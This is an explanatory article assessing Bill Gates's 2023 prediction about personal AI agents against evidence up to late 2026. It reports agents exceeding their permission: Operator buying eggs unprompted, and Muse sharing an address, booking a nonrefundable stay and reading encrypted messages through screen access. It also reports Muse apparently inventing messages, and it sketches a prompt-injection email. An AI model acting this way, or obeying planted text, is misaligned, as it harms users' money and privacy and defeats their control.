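# Bill Gates's November 2023 forecast that AI agents would change computing within five years

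## What Gates predicted in November 2023 and what he has said since

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates forecast in November 2023 that AI agents would change how people use computers within five years. An agent here is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out, using whatever other software it needs. Gates made the forecast on his blog, GatesNotes, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. DeVon's CNBC report, *Bill Gates says today’s software is still ‘pretty dumb’*, dates the post to November 9, so the five years end on November 9, 2028. As of early December 2026, a little over three years have passed.

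Gates began *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* by complaining that people must choose an app for each thing they want to do on a computer. The app that drafts a business proposal, for example, can't help them buy movie tickets. Even the best sites, he wrote, have only a partial picture of a user's work, interests and relationships. A close friend or human assistant can combine such knowledge and act on it, and Gates expected software to do the same.

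### What counts as an agent

Gates defined an agent as software that responds to natural language and can do many different tasks based on its knowledge of the user. He contrasted it with a "bot", his word for most of the AI tools of 2023. A bot works inside one app, generally steps in only when someone types a particular word or asks for help, and keeps no memory from one use to the next, so it doesn't learn the user's preferences. His example was Clippy, the animated paper clip that Microsoft built into Office and later dropped. He mentioned it because critics had pointed out that companies had sold digital assistants before and users had not taken to them. He replied that agents would be far better because they would be more personal and could hold a nuanced conversation.

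Gates distinguished agents from bots in three ways. An agent makes suggestions before the user asks, works across applications, and keeps a record of what the user has done, so it improves over time. In his vacation example, a travel bot finds hotels within a budget, while an agent suggests destinations based on when the user will travel and whether they like to return to the same place every year. The agent also books the kind of restaurant the user enjoys, though the user still makes the final decisions.

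Gates's definition is stricter than the one companies now use, which covers almost any AI system that carries out a series of steps on request. A very capable programming agent that works alone for hours may still not meet his definition, because it has no information about its user's friends or habits and does nothing until someone gives it a task.

### The claims, their dates and a way to score them

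The best-known claim in the post is that "you won't have to use different apps for different tasks." Gates's newsletter, which Heiskanen (2024) quotes, has a more exact version that begins "Five years from now" and names the tasks: drafting a document, making a spreadsheet, scheduling a meeting, analyzing data, sending an email, and buying movie tickets.

This claim can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, it comes true once a person can do all of those things by asking one agent, even if nearly everyone still opens apps. On the strong reading, people must actually have switched to agents. The phrase "won't have to" favors the weak reading. But Gates also wrote that the old way of working would "change completely" and that agents would change how everyone interacts with computers, which is hard to reconcile with only a few people using them.

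A four-step scale keeps the two readings apart, and it works for the other claims too:

1. The ability exists: an agent can do the task at all.
2. It is reliable: the agent does the task correctly so consistently that the user need not check or redo it.
3. It is in wide use: a large share of the people who could use the agent for this task regularly do.
4. It has displaced what came before: the older way of doing the task has shrunk as a result.

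Buying movie tickets illustrates the steps. At step one, an agent has bought a ticket. At step two, it gets the right seats for the right showing on nearly every attempt. At step three, many moviegoers buy tickets this way, and at step four, the theater chains' own apps have lost most of their customers. The steps can happen out of order, as they did with chatbots, which were widely used well before they were reliable.

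Under the weak reading, the forecast would come true once steps one and two have happened, but under the strong reading it would require all four. The table lists the other claims in the post, with the date Gates gave for each and the step at which it would come true.

| What Gates predicted | When | Comes true at |
|---|---|---|
| One request in everyday language takes the place of choosing an app | "In the next five years" | Step 2 (weak reading) or step 4 (strong reading) |
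| Anyone online can have an AI personal assistant far beyond the technology of 2023 | "In the near future" | Step 2 |
| Agents utterly change how people live, online and off | "In the next few years" | Step 3 |
| Agents operate on their own instead of inside word processors and spreadsheets | "Eventually" | Step 1 |
| Agents help patients with basic triage and advice, and help health workers make decisions | No date; slower than other fields | Step 3 |
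| Mental health agents make therapy much cheaper and easier to get | No date | Step 3 |
| Any student who wants one-on-one tutoring can have it, and teachers keep their jobs | No date | Step 2 |
| An agent supports its user as a personal assistant supports an executive | No date | Step 2 |
| An agent reads the reviews, recommends a product and places the order | No date | Step 2 |
| People make and publish an app by describing it | No date | Step 2 |
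| Agents replace search sites, many shopping sites and productivity apps | No date | Step 4 |
| Search advertising, social networking, shopping and productivity software become one business | No date | Step 4 |
| Many companies compete, none dominates, and agents become very inexpensive | No date | Step 3 |
| Earbuds bring the first big breakthrough in how people interact with agents | No date | Step 3 |

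Only the first claim has a clear deadline. "The near future" and "the next few years" are looser, though most readers would take both to end before 2028. Gates expected health agents to come later, because mistakes in health care can kill and he thought people would want evidence that the agents do good overall before trusting them. The predictions about the software business are the boldest in the post but mostly the hardest to prove wrong, since agents could replace search sites as late as 2035 without contradicting what Gates wrote. However, the title and opening promise change soon, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected these shifts to at least begin by 2028.

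### The conditions Gates attached

Gates also listed problems that had to be solved before such agents could exist, the largest of which was memory. An agent needs a database that holds the nuances of a person's interests and relationships, recalls them quickly and keeps them private, and in 2023 nobody had worked out what it should look like. Gates mentioned vector databases as a possible starting point. These store each item as a list of numbers so that a program can search by similarity of meaning.

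Agents also lacked a standard protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. Some of Gates's examples depend on one. To set up a reunion with an old college roommate, for instance, your agent has to find a time with the roommate's agent. Costs had to come down, and prompting had to get easier. Especially in health, developers had to prevent hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

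Gates also raised questions about privacy but did not answer them. He asked who owns the data that people share with an agent, whether the police could use an agent as evidence against its owner, and how to make sure that nobody sees ads related to something they told a therapist agent.

These conditions complicate the scoring. If agents still forget their users in November 2028, Gates could point out that he had named memory as an obstacle. But he stated the five-year forecast without an "if", so the conditions are better read as his account of what might delay agents than as exceptions to the forecast. They also affect different steps of the scale. Memory and a protocol determine whether the full ability exists at all, hallucinations affect whether it is reliable, and cost and privacy affect how many people will use an agent.

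### Earlier forecasts and financial interests

Gates wrote in the post that he had been thinking about agents for nearly 30 years and had discussed them in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*. He believed that by 2023 AI had made them practical. NextDraft's *Commands Performance* traces the forecast to a memo that Gates sent to Microsoft executives in 2017. The sentence it quotes from that memo also appears word for word in the 2023 post, so the quotation is weak evidence of what the memo contained.

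Gates had made other AI forecasts earlier in 2023. In a March essay, which the human resources association SHRM reposted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he considered what AI could achieve in "the next five to 10 years" and ranked it with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Fortune (2023) reported that he also expected developers to largely fix the flaws of existing models in less than two years. That period ended in March 2025, and five months later Gates told CNN that AI still fell short on more complex tasks, according to Fortune (2025). His later comment suggests that the two-year forecast was too optimistic.

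Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, made a similar forecast in September 2023, saying that everyone would have an AI "chief of staff" within five years.

In June 2023 Gates joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt in a $1.3 billion investment in Inflection, Suleyman's company, according to 21CTO's *How Personal AI Agents Will Revolutionize Computing and Society*. Inflection made Pi, a warm, conversational chatbot that VentureBeat judged still far from the personal agent Gates had in mind. Gates's post does not mention Inflection, but he did disclose a stake in Likewise, whose software recommends films and shows, when he used it as an example. He did not need to disclose his tie to Microsoft, though he had left its board in 2020, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) notes.

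These interests are a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat. They do not explain all of it, because he also predicted that agents would replace word processors and spreadsheets, which are among Microsoft's most valuable products. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and the company turned to selling AI to businesses.

### What Gates has said since

For a while Gates repeated the forecast largely unchanged. Windows Central's *Bill Gates predicts "we will all have an AI agent"* reports that he said agents will help people decide what deserves their attention. In the August 2025 CNN interview, he said that the pace of AI's improvement surprised him and that a few times a day he gave it a complex question to research.

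Gates's tone was very different a year later, when *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), published on August 26, declared that a turbulent AI era had arrived and called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed long extracts as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). They deal mostly with lost jobs, criminals and governments that use AI to do harm, and machines that replace human relationships. In a passage that bears directly on the 2023 forecast, Gates expects the biggest change for workers to come once AI can do a job with almost no errors, because companies can then let it run without supervision and will have a strong financial incentive to do so. Displacement therefore depends on the reliability step of the four-step scale.

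*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026), published the same day as the essay, quotes Gates telling Axios that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" and that, robots aside, the bad stuff was imminent. Gates was talking about the benefits of AI in general and did not single out personal agents, so the remark isn't an admission that agents are behind schedule.

Gates told The New York Times, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried, that technology had truly stunned him three times. The first was a graphical user interface in 1980, the second was OpenAI's 2022 demonstration of what became ChatGPT, and the third, in 2026, was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he said such systems are now "in a meaningful sense better than I am." He had predicted in 2023 that agents would write the code for anyone who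 described an app. His shock at Claude Code suggests he had expected this ability to come later, or in a weaker form.

Gates also now expects some developments sooner than he did in 2023. In the November 2023 post, he left the question of what people would do with far less work to "the distant future", and he worried less about rogue agents than about criminals using agents. By August 2026 he wanted a tax on AI use to slow the replacement of workers, and he told the Seattle technology news site GeekWire that a lack of control he had thought many years away was already visible. In December 2026 he wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, and that it is "totally misleading" to expect it to change society only as personal computers and the internet did. His March 2023 essay had grouped AI with those technologies. *Bill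 Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists the measures he proposed, which include safety tests for powerful models and support for displaced workers but nothing about personal agents.

Gates does not appear to have returned to the 2023 forecast to assess it or change its date. He came closest in another part of the August conversation with GeekWire, when he said that people would stop going to separate applications ("You'll just go to your personal agent") and stop buying things themselves. He gave no date for either prediction. He also said that AI does not yet know a person the way a human assistant does, and that a key step was still to come, a lasting memory that an agent carries from one setting to another. Memory is one of the three features he had used to distinguish agents from bots. His own use of AI in 2026, as he described it, was closer to how people use the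 older kind of tool. He asks Claude a question, gets ChatGPT to weigh in, and pastes the exchange into messages to his colleagues.

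## Whether agents can do the work of a personal assistant

The reunion example in Gates's post is a good test of a personal assistant. You say you would like to catch up with your old college roommate, and your agent finds a time and reminds you, just before you arrive, that their oldest child has started college at the local university. A good human assistant could do all of this, and an AI agent can now do most of it, though not every time.

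### How an agent would arrange the reunion

An agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. A program runs some of that text as commands and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates the next command, and the loop continues until its output says that the task is finished.

The agent first has to interpret the request. "Catch up" could mean dinner or a phone call, this week or this summer. The best models of 2023 could already turn such a request into a sensible plan, so this step has changed less than the others.

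Next, the agent needs facts about you, starting with who the roommate is. In November 2023, ChatGPT carried almost nothing from one conversation to the next except short instructions the user could write. OpenAI began testing a memory feature in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. This memory is usually text stored outside the model. Software searches it for relevant passages and adds them to what the model reads, so an agent can miss a fact that it has stored. Agents can also search a user's email and calendar, which is probably how one would learn about the roommate's child. These methods still fall short of the database Gates wanted.

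An agent can act through a direct connection to an app. A calendar might offer it commands such as "list free times" and "create event". In 2023, ChatGPT had such connections, called plugins, to companies such as Expedia and OpenTable, but no common format worked across AI companies. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A service describes its commands once, and any agent that supports MCP can read the list, choose a command and fill in the details. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025.

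If an app has no direct connection for agents, a computer-use agent can operate it as a person would. The agent takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and a new screenshot shows the result. This works with almost any software, but it is slower than a direct connection, and one misread button can send the agent to the wrong page. In 2023, computer use by agents was mostly a research topic.

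Your agent would also need a way to communicate with the roommate's agent. No shared protocol for this existed in 2023, but Google introduced one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and the two exchange messages about a task until it is complete. Google's launch partners were mostly business software and consulting firms, not makers of personal assistants. The protocol also doesn't settle what an agent should tell other people. Gates worried about an agent that would tell a friend, "she's seeing other friends on Tuesday and doesn't want to include you." For now, it is simpler for your agent to email the roommate and read the reply.

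Finally, the agent should check its work, for instance by reopening the calendar to confirm that the dinner is on the right day, and ask for the user's approval before it sends or buys anything. Chatbots in 2023 took few actions, so they had little to check. Current agents look at the result of each action and often notice errors. Deciding when to ask for approval is harder, because an agent that asks about everything saves the user little time.

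### Why reliability lags behind ability

Suppose planning a reunion takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it rises to about 82%. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

The 95% figure is plausible. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents handle single interface components. In one run of 278 tasks, the best of four small, inexpensive models passed 95.1%. Larger models may well do better.

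An agent that gets 95% of steps right would have a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task if its errors were independent and it never corrected them, but neither condition holds. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, it effectively gets 97.5% of steps right, and its chance of finishing rises to 60%. If it repairs four out of five, it does as well as an agent that gets 99% of steps right. Newer agents do correct themselves, which is one reason they can finish tasks far longer than 20 steps. Self-correction helps least with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an invitation to the wrong person.

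### What the tests have found

The best-known test of computer-use agents is *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks on real computer systems, many of which involve several programs. After each task, a script inspects the computer to check whether the agent did what it was told. When the test launched in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. OpenAI's Operator reached 38% in January 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the original human score. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then.

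These scores measure how often an agent succeeds on average, but not whether it would succeed again on the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by running the OSWorld tasks repeatedly. In ten attempts at each task, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on roughly two tasks in five.

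Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, succeeding in 70% of its runs and solving 61% of the tasks in all three attempts. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have solved only about 35% of the tasks all three times. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which helps users because they can learn which tasks to delegate.

Vague instructions caused part of the trouble. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three of three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Feedback from a simulated user after each failed attempt raised it to 63%. Real users would not give this much help, because both the rewriting and the feedback drew on the grading scripts. Still, the result suggests that better memory would also make agents more reliable, because an agent with a good record of its user's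 habits could fill in some of what the user leaves out.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found slower progress. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One set of tasks involved web research and files, and the other involved customer service, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service but hardly at all in the open-ended research tasks, which are closer to a personal assistant's work.

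The overall score is somewhat harsh, though. It penalizes an agent for taking different steps or using different amounts of computing from one run to the next, and someone who wants a dinner booked won't care about either. It is more worrying that newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed but, on the research tasks, no better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent has to recognize when it has probably failed in order to ask its user for help at the right time.

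Agents are quickly getting better at larger jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A client would still be worse off with the agent on most projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

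### From the Humane pin to Muse and Dots

The first products marketed as something like Gates's agent were small devices. In April 2024, the start-up Humane began selling a voice-controlled pin worn on clothing, and Rabbit began shipping the R1, a handheld device that was supposed to operate apps for its owner. Both were slow and often wrong, and the R1 worked with only a few services at launch. Humane sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025 and shut down the pins' online services.

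In October 2024, Anthropic released "computer use", which let developers have its Claude model control a screen. OpenAI released a similar agent for consumers, Operator, in January 2025, with its own web browser. When Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him first. Rabanser and colleagues cite the purchase as an example of an agent bypassing its user's confirmation. In July 2025, OpenAI made Operator part of a broader product, ChatGPT agent.

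Makers of the older voice assistants struggled to catch up. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around language models. A month later, Apple postponed a more personal Siri that it had shown in June 2024. The new Siri was supposed to find facts in a user's messages and email and act across apps, which is close to what Gates had described. In January 2026, Apple and Google said Google's Gemini models would help power it, and promised it for that year.

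The agents of 2026 came much closer to Gates's definition. OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became popular early in the year. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through ordinary messaging apps, and can keep working when nobody is giving it instructions. Two more personal agents, Instinct and Google's Gemini Spark, followed that year. Meta's Muse, launched in September, drew more than 10 million downloads in about two months.

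OpenAI unveiled its own personal agents, called Dots, on September 29. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, they are meant to do tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared delegating to one with delegating to a chief of staff, the same phrase Suleyman had used in 2023. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can work while the user's devices are off.

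Gates's guess that earbuds would bring the first breakthrough has so far been wrong. Some earbuds now translate speech or help people hear, as he expected, but they did not make personal agents popular. Muse and Dots are phone and computer apps that people mostly use through a chat window. Gates was closer when he wrote that an agent with a question would speak to you "or show up on your phone."

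### Muse and Dots in daily use

Several reviewers liked the agents they tried. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* describes how the agent looked through an inbox, found an important message the reviewer had missed, drafted a reply, revised it with the reviewer and sent it. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, the reviewer was most impressed that the agent had noticed something without being asked, as Gates had said agents would.

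*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) was also favorable, and more specific about the flaws. A new Dot starts with little access and asks for more when a task calls for it, and Voorhees found these requests felt natural. But a user could have only one Dot, with one ever-growing conversation that the app couldn't search, and the Dot could connect to only one Mac at a time. These are ordinary limits of a new product, and OpenAI has said it plans to allow more than one Dot.

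The failures with Muse were more serious. In September 2026, Matt Robb let it handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for secondhand goods. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb learned of it only after the buyer had come to the building and waited. Meta said it was investigating, and that in similar cases Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb may have approved the pickup without realizing it, but even then, Muse would not have done its job well, because he didn't understand what he was approving.

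On November 18, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the company's AI agent, Muse, had done without being asked. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes one employee who received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather, despite never having discussed banking with Muse. Others received messages about orders they had not placed. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to other people or whether Muse had invented them. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said many were hallucinations it had already dealt with. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee said Muse had booked a nonrefundable Airbnb stay without permission.

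A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to contact users between sessions, and that it apparently made up the content of the strange messages to have something to send. If so, the feature that makes Muse proactive also caused many of its errors. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, a proactive agent can send a false alarm about your bank account at any hour.

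Neither the reviews nor the internal posts show how often these agents fail. The reviewers wrote mostly about their first days with the product, and many of the posts came from a group that exists to collect complaints. Two dozen reports from Meta's own staff suggest a higher failure rate than the same number from all of Muse's users would. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service make them responsible for what the agent does.

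### Prompt injection and what an agent knows

Agents can fail because of an attack as well as by accident. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. This is possible because the model reads the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. An email about the reunion could contain a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to a stranger.

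The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that the danger is greatest when an agent has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A personal assistant needs all three even to arrange a dinner. Companies limit what agents can reach, require approval for risky actions and train their models to ignore planted instructions. These defenses stop many attacks but not all. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so the agents they tested got even their modest reliability scores with nobody trying to trick them.

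An agent with access to more information can leak more of it. One Meta employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected to Muse. Reuters then tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. According to Paul, Muse read the messages on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac through screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but an agent that can see the screen can still read them.

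Agents also affect people who never signed up for them. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes the concern that Muse's memory will fill with details about its users' friends, family and contacts. Gates's own example has the same problem, because the agent can mention where the roommate's child goes to college only if it stores that fact about a young person who never agreed to it.

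### Ability and reliability on the four-step scale

Four of the claims in the post are about the assistant itself. The table places them on the first two steps of the scale.

| Claim | Does the ability exist? | Is it reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| One request in everyday language takes the place of choosing an app | Yes, for most everyday tasks | Not yet |
| Anyone online can have an AI personal assistant far beyond the technology of 2023 | Yes, though not every agent is available in every country | Not yet |
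| An agent supports its user as a personal assistant supports an executive | Partly; memory and dealings between agents are still weak | No |
| Agents operate on their own instead of inside word processors and spreadsheets | Yes | The claim does not require it |

The last claim has therefore come true. The first also passes step one, since current agents can draft a document, build a spreadsheet, send an email and schedule a meeting, as Gates promised in his newsletter. How close it is to passing step two depends on the task. An agent that drafts an email for its user to read is dependable enough to save time, because fixing a mistake takes a few seconds. But one that spends money or gives out an address needs to be right almost every time, and in late 2026 a careful user would still check its work.

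## Whether agents are replacing apps, shops and search sites

In Gates's post, an agent helps someone buy a camera by reading all the reviews, summarizing them, recommending a model and placing the order once the buyer has decided. By late 2026 many shoppers let AI read and summarize reviews and recommend products, but nearly all of them still placed the order themselves.

### How people shop with AI

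Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that most Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Even if that share doubled every four months, agents would place about 1% of orders in November 2028, the forecast's deadline.

PYMNTS, a company that reports on the payments business, found a similar gap among consumers. Half had bought something with AI's help, but only 14% would trust an AI app to hold their payment card (*AI Has Won the Shopping Trip. Not the Wallet*, 2026).

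Fewer shoppers begin their search with AI than use it at all. One in five began with AI during Cyber Week, the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). The title of PYMNTS's *61 Million Shoppers Now Start Their Search With AI Assistance* (2026) gives the figure for October. In surveys like these, "using AI" may include asking a chatbot for a single gift idea.

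For now, AI is sending customers to shopping sites more than it is replacing those sites. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) puts the one-year rise in AI traffic to US retail sites at 91%. Salesforce's estimate was 67%, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Much of this traffic is people who click a link in a chatbot's answer and land on the shop's own site.

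Order counts miss some of AI's influence. A shopper may discover a new retailer by asking an agent to compare products, then buy somewhere else. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes this problem, which leaves shops unable to tell how many sales began with an agent.

### What Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb reported

Agents do even less of people's everyday ordering. In the week of Halloween 2026, agents made by other companies booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries. Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries that week, so these agents accounted for about 1.6 in every million. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports these figures from Uber's earnings call, along with similarly small numbers at two other companies. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said agents had placed "maybe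 several hundred orders in total" since they started. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that Muse and Instinct made "a very non-material number" of them.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats, so an agent has little time to save. His argument is convincing because typing a request, waiting for the agent and approving the result could easily take longer than 50 seconds.

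Chesky's explanation was almost the opposite. Planning a trip takes a long time, but Chesky said that 80% of travelers like researching their trips. If so, Gates's vacation example was a poor choice, because he assumed people would be glad to hand that work over. But someone can enjoy looking at houses and still want an agent to handle the booking. Airbnb is also building its own agent, which it hopes will eventually help guests plan an entire trip, so Chesky's objection seems to be to other companies' agents.

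All three companies want customers to stay in their own apps, which gives them a reason to play down outside agents. Their numbers are more trustworthy than their explanations, though, because they gave the numbers to investors. They may also have missed some orders placed by agents, which can be hard to spot when they use an app or website the way a person would.

Timing matters more, because Muse had been available for less than two months. It was also offered only in the United States and Canada, and Dots was limited to people on expensive plans. But even if only a fifth of Uber's 320 million worldwide orders came from those two countries, agents would have placed about 8 in every million orders there.

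The same companies have had more success with AI inside their apps. Uber Eats can turn a photo of a handwritten grocery list into a full basket, and Khosrowshahi said these baskets are about twice the average size, though grocery orders may be larger than restaurant orders anyway. DoorDash lets customers order by text message. In Gates's terms, these tools are closer to bots, because each works with one company's service. They make the app easier to use, which gives people less reason to leave it for an agent.

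### How many people use a personal agent

Meta's figures for Muse look much better. On an October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Osmonbekov (2026) adds in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

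Large purchases fit Khosrowshahi's explanation, because comparing $200 items takes much longer than calling a car. But Zuckerberg did not say how many purchases Muse had made, and a few very expensive ones could have raised the average.

According to internal Meta data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week in the weeks after its launch, and more than 4 million used it in some way. The larger figure equals about 1% of the population of the United States and Canada. This is a strong start for such a new product, but it is far from changing how everyone uses a computer. ChatGPT, by comparison, already had about 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025.

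### Shops that welcome agents and shops that block them

OpenAI tried to bring the last step of the camera example, placing the order, into ChatGPT a year before it launched Dots. Its Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online stores, would follow, but few did. In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from the feature and let merchants use their own checkouts instead. Walmart, which had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, said people were about three times as likely to buy when they clicked through to its own site.

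OpenAI is trying again with a feature called Wallet. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), it lets users complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval, and subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in the United States gained access on December 2. They can use it to approve purchases that a Dot proposes, so the agent does the ordering and the user keeps the final decision, as Gates described.

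Other shops, including Amazon, have resisted agents. At a conference in May 2023, Gates had said that once people had a personal agent, "you'll never go to Amazon again," as Goldman Sachs reported. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and sent it into customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that the agent had the customer's permission and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people ads. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

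The dispute matters for the forecast because Gates expected agents to replace many shopping sites by finding the best price without being limited to a few vendors. If the largest online store can lawfully block an agent, the agent's users cannot be sure of getting the best price.

To win shops over, Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a customer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. If it succeeds, the two agents could complete a purchase without anyone opening a web page, but Meta would gain more influence over which sellers people find. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, admitted that adoption "will likely be uneven."

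AI can also bring shops new business. Shoppers whose AI research led them to an unfamiliar store spent more over three months than other AI users, according to PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026). This may only mean that heavy spenders visit more shops, but it gives smaller retailers some reason to let AI agents use their sites.

### Search sites

Gates predicted that agents would replace search sites because they would be better at finding and summarizing information. People now get many of their answers from AI, but a lot of those answers appear on Google's search site. Google places an AI-written summary above the links for many searches, and in 2025 it added AI Mode, which works much like a chatbot.

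The first sign of a decline in search came in May 2025, when Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen that April for the first time. Cue attributed the drop to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing. In February 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, reported that search revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 17% higher than a year earlier. Revenue can rise while use falls if Google earns more from each search, but growth that fast makes it unlikely that people were leaving in large numbers.

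The websites that Google links to are at greater risk than Google itself. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of their visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that produce a summary. Still, Gates was right that people would want software to read the pages for them. Google, which he expected agents to replace, may be the company that has benefited most so far.

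### Word processors and spreadsheets

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Space, which competes directly with Microsoft Office and Google Docs by letting people and agents create documents, spreadsheets and slide decks together. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes the aim as making ChatGPT an operating system for work. But *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several people and agents can edit the same slide deck and leave comments on it, as colleagues do in Google Docs. OpenAI apparently expects people to keep opening documents, even though it sells an agent.

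Microsoft's sales show no displacement either. In January 2026 the company said that businesses paid for more than 450 million subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel. That was about 6% more than a year before. They also paid for 15 million subscriptions to its AI assistant, Copilot, or about one for every 30 Microsoft 365 subscriptions. These figures predate Dots and ChatGPT Space.

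People could also change how they work without canceling their subscriptions. Someone who has an agent build a spreadsheet may still pay for Excel to open it, and an employer may renew licenses that its staff use less and less. Data on how much time people spend in these programs would be a better test.

### Making an app by describing it

Gates expected that people would be able to ask an agent for an app, and it would write the code, design the look, make a logo and publish the app to an online store. Agents can now do most of this, and people who can't program have used them to make working apps. Publishing still takes some human effort. To put an app in Apple's App Store, for example, someone has to register as a developer, pay $99 a year and get the app through Apple's review.

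The analytics firm Appfigures counted about 60% more new apps in the Apple and Google stores in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The count does not separate apps made by beginners from those made by professional programmers who work faster with AI.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Once code is easy to write, developers are held back by other work, such as testing the program, deciding what is worth building and finding people who want it.

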